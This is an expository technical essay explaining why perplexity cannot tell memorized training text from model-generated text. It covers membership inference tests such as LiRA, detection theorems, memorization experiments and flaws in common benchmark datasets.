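# Why model likelihood cannot separate familiar text from model-generated text

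## What perplexity measures and why a text can score low

Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts a text. A low value means that the model gave high probability to the words in the text. Researchers mostly use perplexity to compare models, but they also use it as evidence of where a text came from. Some tests take low perplexity as a sign that the text was in the model's training data. *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (Cheng, Chang and Wu, 2025) lists token probabilities among the ways to find out whether a model has already trained on the questions used to test it. Other tests take low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text.

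A text can have low perplexity for several reasons. In *Spotting LLMs With Binoculars*, Hans, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2024) scored the lyrics of two Bob Dylan songs with Falcon-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network). "Blowin' in the Wind" had a perplexity of about 3, while the unreleased "To Fall In Love With You" had a perplexity of about 27. Someone who saw only the 3, and not the lyrics, couldn't tell whether the training data contained the text many times, the model wrote it, or the text is just easy to predict, as songs with refrains tend to be. We know from other sources that Dylan wrote the song, but we still can't tell how much of the low score is due to its fame and how much to its refrain.

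### From probabilities to perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the context "So long and thanks for" and a vocabulary of only four words. The model assigns "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08.

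To score a finished text, one feeds it to the model and reads off, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The model generates nothing in the process, so it can score anybody's text, including its own. The surprisal of a token is minus the logarithm of that probability. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and the surprisal grows without limit as the probability shrinks. Here is a five-token sentence with invented probabilities and natural logarithms:

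| Token | Probability, given the tokens before it | Surprisal |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| kettle | 0.01 | 4.61 |
| began | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| to | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| whistle | 0.50 | 0.69 |

The surprisals add up to 9.32. Dividing by five gives the average, 1.86, which is the log-perplexity of the sentence, also known as its loss. Perplexity is the exponential of that average, here about 6.4. In general, for a text of N tokens:

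log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | tokens before i)

perplexity = exp(log-perplexity)

Each extra token multiplies the probability of the whole text by a number below one, so without the division by N, long texts would look less likely than short ones merely because of their length. But the average does not show that "kettle" alone supplies half of the total surprisal.

One can read a perplexity of 6.4 as the uncertainty of choosing, at each step, among 6.4 equally likely tokens. *N-gram Language Models*, a chapter of the same textbook, makes the point with a toy language of three color words. If a model gives each color a probability of one third, every text in the language has a perplexity of exactly 3. If the model instead gives "red" 0.8 and the others 0.1 each, the text "red red red red blue" has a perplexity of 1.89. The text and the vocabulary are the same in both cases and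 only the model differs, so a perplexity is always a fact about a text and a model together. It is also only comparable between models that share a vocabulary. (Papers sometimes print the log-perplexity under the label "perplexity". The Dylan songs appear in the Binoculars table as 1.12 and 3.30.)

Entropy is the expected surprisal at a position before the next token is known. It is the average of the possible surprisals, each weighted by the model's probability for that token. In the four-word example, the entropy is 1.21. If the next word is "all", the actual surprisal is 0.82, lower than expected; if it is "that", the surprisal is 2.53. Entropy is high when many continuations are plausible and low when the model assigns nearly all the probability to one.

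### How training and sampling both favor low surprisal

During training, a language model predicts each token in a large body of text from the true tokens before it, and the training procedure adjusts the parameters to make the true next token slightly more probable. This lowers the average surprisal of the training text, which is the same log-perplexity that people later compute as a test score. A model therefore tends to assign a text a higher likelihood than it would have if the text had not been in its training data. *N-gram Language Models* treats this as a problem for evaluation, because a test sentence that slipped into the training data gets "an artificially high probability" and makes the results too good. Membership inference uses the same effect to try to work out whether a given text was in a model's training data.

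The same probabilities used to score text can also generate it. The program draws a token at random from the model's distribution, appends it to the context, and repeats the process with the updated distribution. Likely tokens are therefore drawn more often than unlikely ones. Greedy decoding instead always takes the most likely token, but Jurafsky and Martin note that the result is generic and often repetitive. Plain random sampling occasionally picks an odd token that spoils the sentence, because each odd token is improbable but there are many of them.

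Temperature is the usual control between these extremes. Before converting its raw scores into probabilities, the program divides them by a number τ:

p(token i) = exp(score i / τ) / Σ exp(score j / τ)

A temperature below 1 sharpens the distribution, and one above 1 flattens it. The table gives the textbook's probabilities for the four words. Its last column adds the average surprisal of the drawn word when scored with the ordinary probabilities at temperature 1.

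| Temperature | all | the | your | that | Average surprisal when scored at temperature 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0.84 |
| 0.5 | 0.59 | 0.32 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| 1 | 0.44 | 0.33 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.23 | 1.55 |

So generated text can be more or less predictable, depending on how it was sampled. *Text Generation*, a set of lecture slides by Wiegmann, Hagen and colleagues (2024), includes a passage generated by Mistral-7B at temperature 3 that few people would call predictable. It starts with a professor on her cell phone and moves within a sentence or two to half a planet and one hour in Moscow.

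### Familiar, generated and predictable text

Text can score low because it is familiar, meaning that the training data contained it or near copies of it. For example, the US Constitution's perplexity under Falcon-7B-Instruct was slightly below 2, the lowest of eleven well-known texts that Hans and colleagues tried, and their detector for machine-generated text misclassified it as machine-generated. Not every well-known text scores this low; the first chapter of *A Tale of Two Cities* scored about 15.

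Text can also score low because a language model generated it, even if a different model does the scoring. When Hans and colleagues compared news articles by ChatGPT and by people, a randomly chosen ChatGPT article had lower perplexity under Falcon than a randomly chosen human one about 99 times in 100.

Text can also score low because it is predictable, whoever wrote it and whether or not the model trained on it. Hans and colleagues give the example of "1, 2, 3," followed by "4, 5, 6". That sequence is also familiar, because it is all over the web. A list that counts upward from 48,213 is probably not in any training document, yet after the first few entries each new one is still close to certain.

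A text can belong to more than one of these groups. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) gave Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, the first few words of *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, and it produced nearly the whole book, almost word for word. That output is both machine-generated and training data, so it makes little sense to ask which of the two explains its low perplexity.

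Text can also be both familiar and predictable. Cooper and colleagues ran the Llama models on books published in 2025, after the models' training data ended. Almost nothing in those books got a high probability except popular quotations and the copyright notice, which is formulaic and appears nearly unchanged in many other books. Phi 4, a Microsoft model that had not trained on whole copyrighted books, gave high probability to only a few famous quotations in Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including passages from the King James Bible and a line from a 2004 speech by Barack Obama. Its training data presumably included these quotations from other sources. A passage can therefore be familiar even when the document under examination was never in the training data.

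### What makes a model memorize

Memorized text is the extreme case of familiar text. The model assigns it a very high probability because the training data contained it, often in many copies. The usual test prompts a model with the start of a training passage and checks whether it outputs the exact continuation. Cooper and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities of the 50 tokens in the continuation, and count it as memorized if the product is at least 0.1%. This threshold is strict, since even 50 tokens with a probability of 0.9 each multiply to about 0.5%. Reaching 0.1% requires a typical probability of about 87% per token, or a perplexity of about 1.15.

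Repetition in the training data is the best-understood cause of low perplexity. Its effect is hard to isolate by observation alone, because a model may reproduce a sentence either because the sentence was repeated in the data or because it is simple. In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested the effect experimentally by inserting book passages, biographies and test questions into the training data of models with one and eight billion parameters. They chose at random which texts to insert and how often, from not at all to 256 times. More copies led to stronger memorization. The larger model needed fewer copies, and the same number of copies had less effect in a corpus five times the size. When the copies appeared only in the first quarter of training, the memorization was gone by the end.

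In the eight-billion-parameter model trained on the smaller corpus, four copies of a Wikipedia passage measurably lowered its loss, and so its perplexity, but exact reproduction showed a difference only from sixteen copies. Training on a text can therefore lower its perplexity even when the model can't reproduce it exactly.

In *A Comparative Analysis of LLM Memorization at Statistical and Internal Levels*, Chen, Han and Miyao (2026) found that larger models memorized more in all six model families they examined. The share of memorized sequences rose steadily each time model size multiplied, but it differed between families by up to a factor of 100, so size is a poor guide when comparing models from different developers. Structured text such as code made up the largest share of the memorized sequences in most models, and about three quarters in the Pythia family. The test counted a sequence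 as memorized if the model could reproduce 32 tokens after seeing the previous 32. Because code has strict grammar and plenty of boilerplate, some of those continuations might be guessable without memory.

The effects of repetition and model size on memorization also compound. In experiments reported in *Democratizing AI* (2025), models of 1 to 13 billion parameters memorized under 1% of a set of documents after six passes over it, while two models of 70 billion parameters memorized 47% and 67%.

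Context length also matters because a longer prompt elicits memorized text that a shorter one does not. Cooper and colleagues varied the prompt from 25 to 800 tokens and recovered more of each memorized book as the prompt grew, with diminishing returns. Many passages never became recoverable.

Still, models do not memorize most of their training text. *How much do language models memorize?* (2025) finds that a model's total memorization levels off at a fixed capacity, so a larger dataset leaves less capacity for each text. But a low average can hide large differences between texts. Llama 3.1 70B had memorized only about 0.6% of sampled passages from Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 books, but almost all of Orwell's *1984*.

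### How researchers score a test

A test that uses perplexity ranks texts and then applies a cutoff. The AUC (area under the curve) measures the ranking. It is the probability that the test ranks a random positive, a text of the kind it looks for, above a random negative. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

A test with an AUC below 0.5 ranks pairs wrongly more often than correctly. Suppose a test looks for members, texts that were in the training data, and treats lower perplexity as stronger evidence of membership. Three members have perplexities of 6, 9 and 14. Three non-members have perplexities of 3, 5 and 11, and the first two are low because the texts are formulaic notices. The member has the lower perplexity in only two of the nine possible member/non-member pairs (6 against 11, and 9 against 11), so the AUC is 2/9, or 0.22. The scores do carry information,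 since reversing the test would give an AUC of 0.78, but a user who applies the test as stated will do worse than by guessing.

Real tests can fail this way. Hans and colleagues tried to detect machine-written news articles using only how much two Llama models' predictions differed, without considering how well either model predicted the actual words. The AUC was 0.26, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

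The false positive rate is the share of negatives that a test wrongly flags. Unlike AUC, which measures the ranking, it depends on the cutoff. If the membership test above flags everything with a perplexity under 7, it catches one of the three members and wrongly flags two of the three non-members, a false positive rate of 67%. A good AUC does not guarantee good results at a strict cutoff, which is what matters when a flag means accusing a student of cheating. On student essays, perplexity under a Llama model separated machine from human writing with an AUC of 0.99. When Hans and colleagues set the cutoff to wrongly flag no more than 0.01% of the human essays, the test caught 42% of the machine-written ones.

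## Why memorized and generated text get the same score

Imagine a training corpus of 1,000 documents, 50 of which are copies of one text, and a language model that fits this corpus perfectly. The model gives each text a probability equal to its share of the corpus, so the repeated text has a probability of 0.05 and a text that occurs once has a probability of 0.001. Kandpal, Wallace and Raffel (2022), in *Deduplicating Training Data Mitigates Privacy Risks in Language Models*, call this a "perfect memorization" model. Sampling from it is the same as picking documents at random from the training data, so 1,000 samples will contain the repeated text about 50 times.

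Every text in the corpus has very low perplexity. If the repeated text is 100 tokens long, its total surprisal is 3.0 and its perplexity is about 1.03. A text of the same length that occurs only once has a perplexity of about 1.07. Nearly all of the surprisal falls on the first few tokens, while several documents are still possible, and every token after that is certain.

Now suppose someone finds a copy of the repeated text and knows only that it came either from the corpus or from the model. Bayes' rule gives the odds:

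odds after seeing the text = [P(text | drawn from the corpus) / P(text | sampled from the model)] × odds before seeing it

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. Here it is 0.05/0.05, or 1, so seeing the text doesn't change the odds. If 900 documents in a pile came from the corpus and 100 from the model, the odds are 9 to 1 that this text came from the corpus. The odds are the same for every other document in the pile, including those that occur only once in the corpus, where the ratio is 0.001/0.001.

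No other test of the text would separate the corpus from the model's output, because the two have the same distribution. Any function of the text, including a score from a second model, therefore has the same distribution in both cases. The model's probabilities do perfectly separate fresh human writing from both the training data and the model's own output, because any document outside the corpus has a probability of zero.

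The ratio of 1 depends on sampling at temperature 1. Suppose the other 950 documents are all different, and each distinct text begins with a different token. At a temperature of 0.5, the repeated text would then make up about 72% of the model's output instead of 5%. Someone who knew the temperature and started from even odds could put the odds that the model was the source at about 14 to 1. The text's perplexity would be 1.03 either way.

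Real models can come close to the ideal case. Wikipedia's articles about The Boat Race, a rowing competition, repeat many sentences from one year's article to the next. *How much do language models copy from their training data?* (2021) describes a 100-word passage that occurs 56 times in a training set containing these articles. All three models trained on that set generated the passage.

### The best test is the same for both questions

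Most tests compare either training data or model output with fresh human writing, rather than comparing the two directly. According to a theorem in *Machine Text Detectors are Membership Inference Attacks* (Koike, Dugan and colleagues, 2026), the best test for generated text and the best test for training data use the same score, at least under idealized conditions.

Write P_M(x) for the probability that the model gives to a text x, and P_Q(x) for the true probability of x in human writing. Each test weighs a default hypothesis, H0, against an alternative, H1:

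| Question | H0 | H1 | What varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the model generate x? | A person wrote x, so x is a draw from P_Q | The model generated x, so x is a draw from P_M | The text |
| Did the model train on x? | The model trained on N random human documents | The model trained on x and N − 1 random human documents | The model |

The two setups differ in what is random. Generated text is sampled from a fixed model, whereas a membership test takes a fixed text and treats the rest of the training data, and therefore the trained model, as random.

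The theorem relies on the Neyman-Pearson lemma, a 1933 result about choosing between two hypotheses. Among all tests that keep the false positive rate within a chosen limit, the one that catches the most positives puts its cutoff on the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the observation under H1 divided by its probability under H0. When the question is whether the model generated x, the observation is the text itself, so the best score is P_M(x)/P_Q(x), which completes the proof.

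Dividing a text's probability under the model by its probability in human writing, P_Q, can change which text a test flags first. Suppose a copyright notice of 50 tokens has a probability of 10^-20 both under the model and in human writing. An odd paragraph of the same length has a probability of 10^-60 under the model and 10^-70 in human writing. The notice has a perplexity of about 2.5 and the paragraph about 16, so a test based on perplexity would flag the notice first. A test based on the ratio would flag the paragraph first, because it is ten billion times as probable under the model as in human writing, while the notice's ratio is 1. Nobody knows P_Q, so practical tests use a computable substitute, such as a second model's probability.

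Membership is harder to test because the observation is now the whole trained model. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (2021) frames the problem as a ratio: how likely training was to produce this model if the data included the text, divided by how likely it was if the data didn't. Nobody can compute those probabilities for a large network, so the paper's attack uses only the model's loss on the text. It trains other models with and without the text, fits a bell curve to the losses in each group, and checks which curve better matches the target model's loss.

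Koike and colleagues avoid the extra models by assuming a perfect fit. If the training data contains k copies of x, then P_M(x) is k/N, and the question becomes how likely k copies are under each hypothesis. Write q for P_Q(x). Under H0, each of the N documents is x with probability q, so k has a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in N tosses of a biased coin. Under H1, one copy is certain and the other N − 1 documents are random. With C(N, k) for the number of ways to choose k documents out of N, the likelihood ratio is:

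[C(N−1, k−1) × q^(k−1) × (1−q)^(N−k)] / [C(N, k) × q^k × (1−q)^(N−k)] = k/(Nq)

Since k/N is P_M(x), this is again P_M(x)/P_Q(x), the number of copies in the training data divided by the number expected by chance.

In the corpus of 1,000 documents, if the repeated text x makes up 2% of all human writing, the expected number of copies is 20, and the 50 actual copies give a ratio of 2.5. If x makes up 10%, the ratio is 0.5, which counts as evidence against membership even though the corpus contains x 50 times. This happens because a random corpus can contain x by chance, and H0 allows for that. The theorem is about whether somebody added a copy of x on purpose. This distinction matters for license texts, famous quotations and other passages that appear all over the web, which are also the ones that models memorize best. For most documents it makes no difference, because the chance that another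 person writes the same text word for word is practically zero.

### The bound on the advantage

The theorem also limits how far any test can improve on guessing:

advantage ≤ √(D/8)

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the model from human writing, which is the extra surprisal, averaged over human texts, from scoring with the model instead of the true distribution. To get from D to the advantage, Koike and colleagues use the total variation distance (TV), the largest gap between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of texts. If half the texts are human and half are generated, the best test has an error rate of (1 − TV)/2. Guessing has an error rate of 1/2, so the advantage is TV/2. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result, TV is at most √(D/2), so the advantage is at most √(D/8).

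So the closer a model gets to human writing, the worse even the best detector must do. If D is 0.08, the advantage is at most 0.1, and no detector can be right more than 60% of the time. But D adds up over the tokens of a text, so an average excess of 0.01 per token makes D equal to 2 over 200 tokens. The bound on the advantage is then 0.5, which is the advantage of a detector that is always right.

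The bound is less justified for membership inference. It uses the distance between P_M and P_Q, which is the right distance for detecting generated text. *Some Targets Are Harder to Identify than Others* (2024) shows that the best possible advantage in membership inference depends instead on the distance between what training produces with the text and what it produces without it. That distance varies a lot from text to text, so a single value of D can't describe them all. In the ideal case, a text that nobody else would write occurs either once or not at all, and the best test is almost never wrong. If a text would turn up about 50 times in 1,000 documents anyway, one extra copy hardly changes the count, and the best test is right only about 53% of the time.

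The membership half of the proof needs a perfect memorizer, which gives a probability of zero to every human text outside its corpus. This makes D infinite, so the bound places no limit on the advantage. This doesn't affect the main result, that both tests lead to the same ratio.

### How far real models are from the ideal

The proof assumes unlimited capacity, but a model's capacity is small compared with its training data. *How much do language models memorize?* measures capacity by training small models on random strings, which have no patterns to learn, so only memorization can lower the loss. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The paper mentions a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens. If the figure holds at that size, and if the model divided its capacity evenly across the training data, it would store about two bits for a document of 1,000 tokens.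 Encoding that document at a perplexity of 6.4 would take about 2,700 bits.

The proof also assumes a perfect fit, so that a text's probability is proportional to its number of copies in the training data. Kandpal and colleagues measured how often models with 117 million to 1.5 billion parameters reproduced passages from their training data. A perfectly fitted model would generate a passage with ten copies ten times as often as a passage with one, but these models generated it about 1,000 times as often. They also reproduced passages much less often than a perfectly fitted model would, and the gap was largest for passages that occurred only once.

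Most text in a large corpus is of that kind. Koike and colleagues note that language models typically make only one pass over their data, and that something other than P_M(x) may then be a better guide to membership. More passes bring a model closer to the ideal. Kandpal and colleagues found that doubling the number of passes roughly tripled the number of training passages the model reproduced.

The argument from identical distributions also fails when a model fits its training data imperfectly. A perfect memorizer generates only training text, but in one of the real models, only about 1 in 1,000 generated 100-character passages was a copy of training text. Training text and generated text are therefore mostly different texts, so telling them apart is possible, at least in principle.

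Finally, the proof treats P_M(x) as a sufficient statistic, meaning that once you know the probability of x, nothing else about the model helps you decide whether it trained on x. Koike and colleagues derive this in an appendix, again by assuming a perfect fit. A perfect memorizer is just a table of how often each document occurs. If x takes up 50 of the 1,000 places, the other 950 contain random draws from the rest of human writing whether or not somebody added a copy of x, so the rest of the table doesn't help you tell whether somebody did.

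Unlike a table, a neural network uses the same parameters for all documents, so training on one text also changes the probabilities of paraphrases and of other texts on the same subject. A tester could use those probabilities as well.

Sablayrolles, Douze and colleagues (2019) showed in *White-box vs Black-box* that the best membership test depends on a single number, the loss. They assumed that training picks the model's parameters at random, and that a set of parameters becomes exponentially less likely as its training loss rises. Suri, Zhang and Evans (2024), in *Do Parameters Reveal More than Loss for Membership Inference?*, argue that this assumption fails for stochastic gradient descent, the usual family of training methods, which adjusts the parameters in discrete steps on small batches of data. In their analysis, the optimal score depends on both the loss and how the loss would respond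 to changes in the parameters, so computing it requires access to the parameters. Their proof also relies on assumptions, such as the loss being roughly quadratic near its minimum, and they tested the resulting attack only in simple settings.

Loss alone can be enough to test whether a model was trained on a data point, even if the model hasn't memorized it perfectly. *Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) analyzes a linear model in which training on a data point multiplies its loss by a known factor below one. For an attacker who sees only the model's outputs, the optimal test is a cutoff on the loss. Language models aren't linear, so this result may not apply to them.

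### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem compares generated text and training text, each with fresh human text. In both comparisons, a high ratio is evidence that the text is not fresh human writing. A high ratio alone therefore can't show whether the model trained on a text or generated it, and a test built to detect one kind of text will tend to flag the other.

The theorem doesn't cover a third comparison, between training text and generated text. No test can separate these two in the ideal case, but some function of the token-level predictions might if the model is imperfect. The theorem also doesn't imply that a method is equally accurate at the two tasks it does cover. Koike and colleagues acknowledge this, although in their experiments the methods that ranked high on one task tended to rank high on the other.

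One reason to think such a function might exist is that a text's overall probability doesn't show how that probability is spread across tokens. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 have the same perplexity as three tokens with probabilities of 1, 1 and 0.125. Some membership tests use this difference. *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark for such tests, describes one called CAMIA that measures the slope of the loss over a text, how much the loss fluctuates, and how many outliers it has. The idea is that the loss on training text falls more smoothly as the context grows.

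Sun and Cai (2026), in *Token-Level Likelihood-Array Regression for Membership Inference and AI-Generated Text Detection*, go further. They score every token several times, once with all of the preceding text as context and then with shorter and shorter pieces of it. A regression then learns from labeled examples which parts of this array of scores matter. One version looks at each score separately. Another also looks at pairs of scores for the same token, and so can pick out a token that is unlikely given the last few words but likely given the whole text. The table shows the range of AUCs over five scoring models:

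| Question | Likelihood alone | Array, scores taken separately | Array, with pairs of scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was the text in the training data? | 0.531–0.647 | 0.914–0.960 | 0.953–0.983 |
| Did GPT-4o write the text? | 0.644–0.824 | 0.985–0.996 | 0.987–0.995 |

The pairs of scores clearly help detect membership but make almost no difference in detecting generated text. The regression also relies on different context lengths and text positions for the two tasks. This suggests that training text and generated text produce different patterns in the token-level predictions.

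It is only a suggestion, because Sun and Cai never compared memorized text with generated text. Their membership result is probably inflated. They counted Wikipedia articles from before 2017 as training data and articles from 2023 onward as non-members, so the regression could have learned to tell older subjects from newer ones.

Kandpal and colleagues came closer to the missing comparison. They used three scores to try to tell model-generated passages that were copies of training text from 25,000 generated passages that were new. Each score divides a measure of how easy a passage is by the model's perplexity on it. The three measures were: the passage's perplexity under another model, its compressed size, and the model's own perplexity on it in lowercase letters. For passages with many copies in the training data, the AUC was as high as 0.90. For passages that occurred only once, all three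 scores were close to guessing.

The lowercase score is the most interesting of these because it uses only the model's own predictions. On a larger model trained on the C4 web corpus, it reached an AUC of 0.86. The copied passages in this experiment were all model output, but they were identical to the originals, and identical texts get identical scores in the same context. The result therefore also applies to their human-written originals. So for heavily duplicated text, a model's predictions can often separate memorized text from newly generated text.

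That may still not be reliable enough. With a cutoff that wrongly flagged 0.1% of new passages, the best score detected up to 60% of copies of the text repeated most often in the training data, but only 10% of copies of text that occurred there once. Only about 1 in 1,000 generated passages was a copy, so even at the 60% rate, more than half of the flagged passages would be new text.

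## How much a low loss reveals about training data

Kandpal and colleagues tried scores that identified training text when it had many copies in the data but failed when it occurred only once. Most documents in a training corpus occur about once, so how much a low loss reveals about training data depends largely on how far a single exposure lowers a text's loss.

### From one cutoff to a separate comparison for each text

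The simplest membership test goes back to Yeom, Giacomelli and colleagues (2017), in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*. It takes a low loss under the target model, the one whose training data is in question, as evidence of membership. They proved that the success of one version depends on overfitting, which is the gap between a model's loss on new data and its loss on training data. Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B, and the tester answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. Averaged over many data points, the share of "non-member" answers is then the average loss divided by B, for new data and training data alike. Subtracting one share from the other gives:

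true positive rate − false positive rate = (average loss on new data − average loss on training data) / B

If an image classifier makes mistakes on 10% of new images and 2% of its training images, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 8 percentage points. The theorem doesn't directly apply to language models because the surprisal of a token has no upper limit, but a loss cutoff still works only if their loss differs between training text and new text. Yeom and colleagues also show that a model can leak membership without overfitting, by constructing a rigged training procedure that leaves almost no gap in loss between training and new data but still reveals the training data to anyone who knows which queries to send.

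Another problem with a single cutoff for all data is that some items are easy whether or not the model trained on them. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* demonstrates this with an image classifier trained on half of a dataset. The model had trained on none of the 1% of images with the highest loss, and on only 48% of the 1% with the lowest loss. So a very low loss was no evidence that the model had trained on an image, though a high loss was excellent evidence that it had not.

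The paper's own attack, the one that compares two bell curves of losses, is called the likelihood ratio attack or LiRA. It asks instead whether the loss is low for this particular text. For a language model the steps are:

1. Draw many random training sets from the same kind of data that the target model trained on, half of them with the text and half without it, and train a reference model on each.
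2. Record every reference model's loss on the text, and fit one curve to the models that trained on it and another to the rest, using each group's mean and variance.
3. Compute the target model's loss on the text, and divide the height of the first curve at that point by the height of the second. A high ratio is evidence of membership.

Here are two texts with invented numbers:

| Text | Mean loss, trained on it | Mean loss, not trained on it | Standard deviation of both | Target's loss | Ratio |
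|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copyright notice | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.90 | 1.1 |
| Odd paragraph | 2.60 | 2.90 | 0.10 | 2.62 | 49 |

A cutoff on the loss would flag the notice before the paragraph. LiRA flags the paragraph, because a model that had never seen it would be unlikely to give it a loss as low as 2.62, whereas any model gives the notice a loss of about 0.9.

The reference models take a lot of compute to train, but the same ones can be reused for every text. If each trains on a random half of a large pool, every text in the pool is in about half of the training sets. A variant that needs less compute uses only models that did not train on the text and estimates how often such a model would reach a loss as low as the target model's.

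The comparison clearly improves accuracy on text. In the paper, a small GPT-2 model was trained for 20 passes on half of a set of one million Wikipedia sentences. With equal numbers of members and non-members, a single cutoff on the loss was right 50.0% of the time, no better than guessing, while LiRA was right 65.6% of the time. But at a false positive rate of 0.1%, where performance matters most, LiRA caught only 1.4% of the members.

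LiRA also depends on overfitting. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) reports that the attack's success follows the ratio of a model's test loss to its training loss so closely that the ratio can substitute for running the attack.

### What 4,000 models showed about a single exposure

Developers usually train large models for about one pass over the data, or epoch, rather than twenty. For years nobody had run a strong attack under those conditions, because it requires training a language model from scratch a hundred times or more. Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) ran such attacks in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, training more than 4,000 GPT-2-type models, with 10 million to 1 billion parameters, on parts of the C4 web corpus. For each attack they drew training sets at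 random from a pool twice as large, so members and non-members differed only by chance. The largest pool held 100 million documents.

In the main experiment, each model made one pass over about 20 training tokens per parameter, a common ratio for getting the most out of a fixed amount of computation. LiRA used 128 reference models per attack. Using 256 improved the AUC by only 0.2%, so adding more would not have changed much.

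| Parameters | AUC |
|---|---|
| 10 million | 0.592 |
| 85 million | 0.699 |
| 140 million | 0.683 |
| 302 million | 0.689 |
| 489 million | 0.547 |
| 604 million | 0.654 |
| 1,018 million | 0.553 |

The attack works, but it never reaches 0.7 and is close to guessing on the largest model. Hayes and colleagues expected similar results at every size because the training data grew in proportion to the model, and they have no firm explanation for the jumps between sizes. When they trained models of all sizes on the same 8.3 million documents, the larger models were consistently easier to attack.

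Repetition helped the attack a lot. Its AUC was 0.620 on a 44-million-parameter model trained for one pass over its data. When the same model was trained for two passes over half of the data, keeping the total amount of training the same, the AUC was 0.628 after the first pass and 0.744 after the second. On a 140-million-parameter model, the AUC rose from 0.573 to 0.797 over ten passes. The 0.573 is well below the 0.683 in the table, probably because the learning rate was different, so ordinary training choices can apparently matter about as much as a second pass. However, repetition mostly improved the average ranking. At very low false positive rates, the attack on the 44-million-parameter model did slightly worse after the second pass than after the first.

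Long documents and those that came late in training were easier to identify than others. But many results were close to a coin flip and could change with the random order of the training data.

Hayes and colleagues also looked at the 1,000 documents that LiRA most confidently marked as members of the 140-million-parameter model's training data. Of these, 713 were members, so 29% of the flags were wrong. They then gave the model the first 50 tokens of each document and computed the probability of the next 50. For the easiest member to extract, that probability was about 1 in 100,000, so it would take around 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of generating the passage. They found no correlation between how easily LiRA identified a document and how easily the model could reproduce it.

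How far these numbers apply to current models is uncertain. A model with 8 billion parameters and 15 trillion training tokens has almost 1,900 tokens per parameter, not 20, which should weaken each document's effect on the model. But larger models memorize more from the same data, which has the opposite effect. The results are more convincing as a limit on methods that use less compute. An outsider testing a commercial model has no reference models with the same architecture, trained on the same kind of data, and would probably do worse than LiRA did here.

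### Why earlier tests seemed to work

In 2023 and 2024, several papers reported surprisingly high AUCs of around 0.8 for tests that used no purpose-trained reference models. These tests scored texts by variations on the loss, such as the loss on only the least likely tokens. The problem was the test data. Developers rarely reserve a random sample of their corpus as known non-members, so researchers used older texts as members and texts from after the model's training cutoff as non-members. WikiMIA, the most popular of these datasets, contrasts Wikipedia pages about events before 2017 with pages about events from 2023 onward.

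In *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) avoided the date gap by using the Pythia models, whose training corpus, the Pile, has a held-out test set. They ran five tests on models of up to 12 billion parameters, and almost every AUC was below 0.6. On Wikipedia articles, a cutoff on the largest model's loss gave an AUC of 0.516. When they replaced the held-out articles with Wikipedia articles written from August 2023 onward, this AUC rose to 0.680, and the AUC of a test that subtracts another model's loss rose from 0.579 to 0.796.

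They traced the change to overlap in wording. On average, more than 30% of the seven-word sequences in an ordinary held-out Wikipedia article also occurred in the training data, compared with 13.9% for the newer articles. Selecting held-out articles with little overlap had a similar effect to selecting newer ones. The loss's AUC rose to 0.666 on Wikipedia and from 0.506 to 0.780 on biomedical papers. A low loss can therefore indicate that a text resembles the training data, but it doesn't establish that the model trained on that text.

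A low loss can reveal that a passage resembles training data only if the resemblance is in the exact wording. Duan and colleagues replaced 5% of the tokens in training passages with others of similar meaning. At a cutoff that wrongly flagged 10% of real unseen passages as training data, the loss test flagged only 2.3% of the altered Wikipedia passages. The swaps presumably made the text clumsier, which raised the loss by more than familiarity lowered it.

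Das, Zhang and Tramèr (2024), in *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models*, tried to identify training texts, or "members", without using the model. On WikiMIA, the best published test caught 43.2% of members at a false positive rate of 5%. Checking whether the latest date in a passage was before 2023 caught 52.3%, and a classifier that looked only at which words occurred caught 94.7%. Methods of this kind beat the best published results on all eight datasets they tested, including one with images. Even a narrow gap between the dates of members and non-members left differences that such methods could use. In one dataset, the members were physics, mathematics and computer science papers from February 2023 and the non-members were papers from March 2023, but the March papers were about 25 times as likely to contain "GPT-4" or the name of a file used for one conference's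 submissions.

In *SoK*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2024) independently found the same flaw in six datasets that more than ten papers had used. The tests in those papers may still detect something, but we can't tell from the reported numbers.

Meeus and colleagues recommend restoring randomization to the design. Researchers can use a corpus with a random held-out part, insert random unique texts before training, or fine-tune a model on a random subset. Hayes and colleagues' random training sets and the passages inserted in *Hubble* both meet this standard, so a classifier that ignores the model should do no better than guessing on either.

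### Completing a text the model never saw

Instead of using the loss, some researchers judge whether a text was in the training data by checking whether the model can complete it, which is the usual test for memorization. Completion depends on the same probabilities as the loss, although it looks like stronger evidence. With greedy decoding, a model reproduces an ending exactly if each token is the one it rates most probable, and that can happen because the ending is easy to guess.

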